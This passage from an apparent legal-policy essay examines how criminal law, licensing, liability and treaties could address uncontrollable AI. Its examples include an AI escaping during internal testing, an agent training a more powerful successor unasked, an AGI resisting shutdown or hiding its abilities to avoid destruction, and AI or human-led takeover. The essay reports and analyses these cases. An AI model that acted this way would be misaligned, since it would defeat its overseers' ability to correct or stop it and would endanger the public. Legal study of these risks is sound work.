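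Whistleblowers would need protection from their bosses. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. According to *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime*, Staley was the only individual to face enforcement action in the first six years of Britain's rules on senior managers in finance. He kept his job at the time, and other employees may have learned more about the risks of speaking up from that than from the fine.

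Immunity should have limits, because a company could otherwise run a dangerous test, report the escape the same afternoon and repeat the test a month later. In American aviation, pilots who report an accidental violation to NASA within ten days usually avoid a penalty, but not if they broke the rule deliberately or caused an accident. Legislators could offer AI developers similar protection for a first escape and withdraw it if the developer continued without fixing the cause.

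Supporters of a criminal law also say that it would be valuable even if nobody went to prison. Slabe argues that damages merely move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. A clear prohibition could also help a safety engineer whose manager wants to skip a test, because a warning that this would be a crime is harder to dismiss than a personal worry. The parliamentary commission that recommended the bankers' offence argued that it would at least make managers pause before acting. Black and Kershaw hoped so too, but warned that the effect might weaken if prosecutors never brought a case or brought one and lost.

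### Licences, fines and damages

*AI Accountability from the Outside In* suggests that AI may eventually shift legal responsibility almost entirely to companies, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role. Hardly anyone would then face the threat of prison, and legislators would have to rely on measures that work against companies.

Administrative fines are easier to impose than criminal ones because the regulator does not need to convince a jury. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. If launching early is worth $1 billion, that fine outweighs the gain only if the chance of paying it is more than two in three. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the European market. This power may deter companies more than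 the fine because it takes away part of the profit that made the risk worthwhile.

American politicians have proposed stronger powers, several of which Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under both, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models.

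The July escape shows the difference between the two proposals. A rule requiring approval before release would not necessarily have stopped OpenAI from testing an internal model that it never planned to release. An on-site evaluator might have seen the alarm on 27 June and asked why the test was continuing. But evaluators can come to sympathise with the company they work in, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Neither proposal was law in early December 2026.

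Civil liability doesn't require a regulator, but it does require a victim willing to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants developers to be strictly liable for the damage their systems cause. Because there might be no court left to award damages after a catastrophe, Weil also proposes that courts add punitive damages after a smaller accident for the catastrophe that could have happened.

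A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use when they assess safety rules, that is a loss of $80 billion. If the same project had a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that a court could try, the damages for that accident would have to be $800 billion to make the developer's expected liability equal the $80 billion. No AI company could pay that, and a company that $100 billion would bankrupt has no added reason to avoid owing $800 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, because insurers would inspect developers and charge careless ones more, but no insurer could cover the largest.

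Requiring a licence avoids this problem because the regulator can refuse permission before anyone is in danger. A licensing law still needs a penalty for people who ignore it or lie to get a licence, and prison is easiest to justify for these offences. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. American prosecutors did not have to prove that the exhaust had made anyone ill. In 2017, an engineer, James Liang, received 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, received seven years. A year later, prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

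## What would such a crime fail to cover?

Volkswagen's Martin Winterkorn avoided an American trial by staying in Germany, and the head of a foreign AI laboratory could avoid one by staying in their own country. A crime of releasing uncontrollable AI could also fail to cover domestic dangers, such as someone keeping perfect control of an AGI and using it to take over the country.

### Nine scenarios

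The table assumes that the system meets each text's definition and that everything happens in the country whose law applies, except in the case of the foreign laboratory. The S. 5493 column combines the introduced bill with its sponsors' summary, and the Sobel bill column follows ControlAI's draft.

| Scenario | Magata's design | Mamak's design | S. 5493 | Sobel bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist deliberately releases a system | Only if the terrorist also developed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
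| A laboratory releases a system it believed safe | Uncertain; Magata sets no mental element | Only if the laboratory was careless | Yes, if it was at least reckless about a banned trait | Yes, if it was at least reckless in developing the system |
| A system escapes during internal testing | Yes, if it lacked an appropriate safety system | Only if the laboratory was careless | Yes, for developing, possessing or using it | Not for the escape; possibly for developing it |
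| A thief steals the weights | Thief: no. Developer: uncertain | Thief: yes, on releasing the system. Developer: uncertain | Thief: yes, for possession | Thief: only on running the system |
| A stranger makes an open-weight model dangerous | Stranger: yes, without a safety system. Publisher: uncertain | Stranger: yes, on releasing it. Publisher: uncertain | Stranger: yes. Publisher: uncertain |
| The country's own military builds a system | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Banned, but uncertain whom prosecutors could charge |
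| A foreign laboratory builds a system | Not without worldwide rules | Uncertain | Uncertain | No, if all the work is abroad |
| An AI builds a successor without human instruction | Uncertain | Only if a person's carelessness led to it | Yes, if the first AI could automate AI research | Uncertain |
| Someone uses a fully controllable AGI to seize power | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |

S. 5493 covers the most scenarios, but mainly because its list of traits is so broad that it probably includes models already in use.

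### Terrorists and thieves

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks* argues that the debate about AI dwells on "Terminator scenarios" and neglects the more pressing threat from bad actors. Magata's design has this weakness because it punishes researchers who leave out a safeguard, so a terrorist who copies and releases somebody else's AGI has not committed the offence. A long prison sentence may not deter a terrorist anyway, and the main benefit of a specific crime would be to let the police make an arrest before the release.

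Under S. 5493, a thief is guilty as soon as he knowingly has a copy of a banned model. ControlAI's draft has no possession offence, so a thief in London would not be guilty under it until he ran the system. Theft law might not help, because in *Oxford v Moss* (1979) an English court held that a student who had dishonestly read an exam paper in advance could not be guilty of stealing the information in it. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on hacking law.

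None of the four texts clearly makes it a crime for a developer to leave the weights badly guarded. British law already deals with a similar problem in biology. Since 2001, the police have been able to order laboratories that hold dangerous germs to improve their security, and ignoring such an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime. The British government might accept a similar rule for AI. It opposes Sobel's bill, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it is still open to narrower measures on national security.

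### A published model that a stranger changes

In 2023, researchers undid most of the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 model by retraining it for less than $200. A company could therefore publish a model that passes every test, and someone else could make it dangerous a week later by retraining it.

The stranger would be guilty under most designs, but the company might not be. English courts are reluctant to blame one person for another's free choice. In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin, because the user had chosen to inject himself. A company accused under a law like Mamak's could similarly argue that the stranger, not the company, had introduced the uncontrolled AGI.

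The American sponsors' summary deals with this better by including any system that somebody could "easily" modify into a superintelligence. A statute could define "easily" more precisely by setting a maximum cost for the modification, such as $100,000 of computing power. But retraining gets cheaper as methods improve, so the cost of modifying a model that was legal when published might fall below the limit three years later, when the company can no longer recall it. For the law to be fair, the court would have to judge the company by the methods known when it published the model.

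### A successor that nobody ordered

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy up its software, and the agent uses spare chips to train a more powerful model. *‘Hard AI Crime’* describes a harmful act for which no human is criminally responsible, and this would be a clear example. The British offence of automated AI research would not apply, because it requires someone to pursue such research intentionally. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the company had been reckless in building the first agent.

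A possession offence would partly fill the gap. If the company found the new model on Monday and still had it on Friday, it would have had time to delete the model and could be guilty of possessing it, whoever or whatever had made it. The offence would not help if the model had already copied itself to computers whose owners knew nothing about it.

### A controllable AGI in the wrong hands

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI. Mamak's offence would not apply to these people, because an AGI that does what they tell it is under control. Better methods of control might even make a coup easier, because plotters could use an obedient AGI in place of the soldiers and officials they normally need, who can refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because an elite unit refused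 to storm the Russian parliament building.

Overthrowing the government is already a crime, but some existing offences require more than one person. The American crime of seditious conspiracy, which also carries up to 20 years in prison, requires at least two. Someone who plotted a coup with only an AGI would not meet that requirement, and prosecutors might have to wait until the rebellion began. The two bills would apply as soon as somebody developed such a system, however well its owner controlled it.

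### When nobody releases anything

A gradual loss of control might begin with ordinary business decisions. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve small loans. The AI makes fewer mistakes than the staff, so the bank lets it approve large loans too, and other banks do the same to keep their costs down. Hospitals and ministries also start handing decisions to AI. Twenty years later, the people who knew how to do the work have retired, and nobody can switch the systems off without stopping wage payments and the supply of medicine.

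Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this process "gradual disempowerment". In their 2025 paper of that name, they argue that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces both, people could lose their influence even if no AI system rebels.

Causation would be an obstacle to any prosecution. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and if one bank had refused to use AI, the result would have been the same. Each decision may also have been sensible at the time. Magata wants to protect the "autonomous existence of humankind", and this kind of harm fits that interest well. But the offences Magata suggests would not cover it, since every system might have an excellent safety program.

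Regulation suits the problem better. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems. A legislature could also require power companies and hospitals to hold a yearly exercise in working without AI. Criminal law would then have a modest role, such as punishing a manager who faked the results.

### Which country's courts?

A country can normally punish crimes on its own territory, whoever commits them. It can often also punish acts elsewhere that cause damage at home. In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and in 1927 an international court ruled that it had the right to.

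If an AI escaped from a laboratory abroad and copied itself onto computers in London, Britain could claim the right to prosecute its developer, but only if Parliament had given the courts that power. The Computer Misuse Act gives them that power over foreign hackers who attack computers in Britain. ControlAI's draft excludes activities wholly outside the United Kingdom, and it is uncertain whether the arrival of a copy would bring the developer's work within its scope.

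American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. But S. 5493 bans funding as well as building, so an investor in New York who paid for a banned system in Singapore might be guilty even if the engineers there were not. If Poland enacted Mamak's offences, its courts could try foreigners who acted abroad against Polish interests, but generally only if the act was also a crime in the country where it happened.

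Extradition also requires the act to be a crime in both countries. In May 2000, the "Love Bug" virus spread from the Philippines to millions of computers. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila, but the Philippines had no law against spreading a virus, so prosecutors dropped the case and the United States could not have him extradited. The Philippines passed a suitable law the following month, too late to apply to him. AI developers in a country where releasing uncontrollable AI is not a crime would be equally safe, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens in any case.

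### Military programmes and immunity

One country's courts cannot put another country on trial, and a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister is immune from prosecution abroad. A Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who was accused of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that Belgium had to cancel the warrant.

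Scientists who build an AI on their government's orders could often claim immunity too, because they were performing official acts. There are exceptions, such as in 1999, when the House of Lords refused to give Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, immunity from torture charges. But that decision rested largely on a treaty, joined by both Chile and Britain, that made torture a crime, and no such treaty exists for AI.

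A country's own armed forces may also be exempt. S. 5493 provides that "no person" may develop a banned system, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). American courts presume that "person" does not include the government, so unless the bill defines it differently, the Pentagon might remain free to develop one. ControlAI's draft expressly binds the Crown, but British statutes that do so often protect the Crown from prosecution and leave only its employees liable.

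### A treaty that requires a crime

A treaty could fill some of these gaps by requiring every member country to create the same offence. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member to make the banned activities a crime for everyone on its territory and for its citizens anywhere in the world. The UN Convention against Torture, which was applied in Pinochet's case, requires members either to extradite suspects or to pass their cases to local prosecutors. If an AI treaty included both rules, a developer could not avoid trial just by moving to another member country.

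The UN Security Council could act faster. In 2004, it ordered every country to pass laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar order could cover AI companies. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto it, and would be unlikely to let it restrict their own armed forces.

### Lessons from the International Criminal Court

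Even a good treaty needs enforcement. In Opinio Juris, Oscar Pearce considers a treaty that pauses AI development, perhaps by limiting the computing power developers may use. A company might break the limit in one country and profit from the results in another. Pearce calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" and thinks no single government could reasonably check everything a company does abroad. Nuclear treaties offer limited guidance because they regulate governments, whereas private companies will probably do most AI development.

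Pearce therefore recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. An AI tribunal could likewise leave OpenAI to American prosecutors and step in only if they did nothing. The ICC's members must also help it arrest suspects and collect evidence. A similar duty would matter for an AI tribunal if a company, its engineers and its data centre were all in different countries.

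Pearce acknowledges that the comparison with the ICC has limits. The court cannot try companies, the crimes it deals with may seem far worse than training too large a model, and governments are unlikely to give it power over AI. Members do not always cooperate with it either. Mongolia, a member, welcomed Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite the court's warrant for his arrest. The United States and China, where many of the leading AI companies are based, have never joined. Legislators could still borrow the court's rules on when to step in, but they should not expect similar rules to work against a powerful country that refuses to cooperate.

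### Postericide

Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist at the University of Exeter, suggests a new international crime called "postericide". *Endangering Humanity* (2017) defines it as intentional or reckless conduct that is fit to bring about the extinction or near-extinction of humanity, so a court would not have to wait for the extinction. The idea came from work on climate change, but it could apply to a president who recklessly ordered the release of a military AI. The crime of genocide would not cover that order, because it requires an intention to destroy a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

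To convict someone of postericide, prosecutors would have to prove that the conduct could have led to human extinction, which may be even harder than proving that a system was uncontrollable. The crime would also not cover a future in which machines ruled but most people survived.

Adding a crime to the ICC's list takes a long time. Its members agreed on a definition of aggression in 2010, but the court could not try anyone for it until 2018. The court still cannot try citizens of non-member countries for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. If postericide came with the same restriction, it would not apply to American or Chinese developers without a referral.

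### Why shared rules might fail

Miskolczi doubts that countries could agree on common rules, because they want to protect different values. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal manipulation, for example, while Chinese rules from 2023 ban AI practices that contradict the socialist system. Even if they did agree, some would try to evade the rules, and Miskolczi has no doubt that secret research is already going on. Miskolczi argues that people are curious, greedy and eager for power, which is why the world has thousands of nuclear warheads, and concludes that somebody will create AGI even if the law forbids it.

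History supports part of this argument. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. But imperfect treaties can still reduce the danger. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today only nine do. The Americans and the Soviets also negotiated several arms treaties although they shared few values. China and the United States can likewise disagree about socialism and still see that neither would benefit from an AI that nobody could control.

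Miskolczi would prefer to recognise AGI as a legal person, as New Zealand has done with a territory sacred to indigenous people, and to teach it by good example. Miskolczi points out that hackers already influence advanced AI systems through empathy and cunning rather than by changing their code. This is a weak reason for optimism, because an AI that hackers can talk into misbehaving would also learn from bad examples.

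### Changing the incentives of AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, welcome laws against human misuse of AI but consider them insufficient. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, expect that some AGIs will have goals that people do not share. People will then want to switch such an AGI off, which gives it a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a reason to act sooner. The following invented numbers illustrate the problem, with the humans' payoff first:

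| | AGI stays peaceful | AGI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and the AGI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AGI would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off and has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off would not help much either, because people could not convincingly promise to respect it.

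Salib and Goldstein would instead let AGIs make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits. People might give an AGI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and an attack would put an end to future deals. Suppose that after an attack, both sides get only 1 in every later round. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, staying peaceful is better when

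3 ÷ (1 − *p*) > 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

This is true if *p* is more than 50 per cent. An AGI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

The calculation assumes that an attack leaves both sides worse off in later rounds. An AGI that could defeat humanity completely might gain more by taking our land and electricity than by trading with us. Salib and Goldstein reply that even if AI becomes better than people at everything, its time may be so valuable that it is worth paying people to do some of the work. This explains why an AGI might hire people, but not why a much stronger one would respect their property. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could help a hostile AGI gain power, though they think this less likely than it seems.

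Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also warn that existing law will make the danger worse. The two bills might add to it, because both provide for destroying banned systems, and an AGI that understood this would have a reason to hide its abilities. But giving rights to an AGI would matter only once one existed, while criminal penalties for developers could work earlier, when people are still deciding whether to build it.

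### What a partial ban could still do

According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. How long a national ban would delay AGI depends on how far foreign companies are behind American ones and how much they rely on them. If American companies are 24 months from building AGI and a foreign rival is six months behind them, a ban that stops only the Americans means AGI arrives after 30 months, provided the rival continues at the same speed. If the rival has been learning from American research and works at half speed without it, AGI takes 60 months. The delay would be shorter if American engineers moved abroad to join the rival.

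Governments could use the extra time to negotiate, and a national criminal law has led to a treaty before. In 1977, the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. American exporters complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. Congress kept the ban and, in 1988, asked the president to seek an international agreement. In 1997, more than 30 countries signed a convention that required each to pass a similar law.

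That took 20 years, which would be far too slow if a rival were only months behind. A smaller agreement might be quicker. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants the United States and China to agree on basic inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement would not ban anything, but both countries would need inspectors for any later ban.
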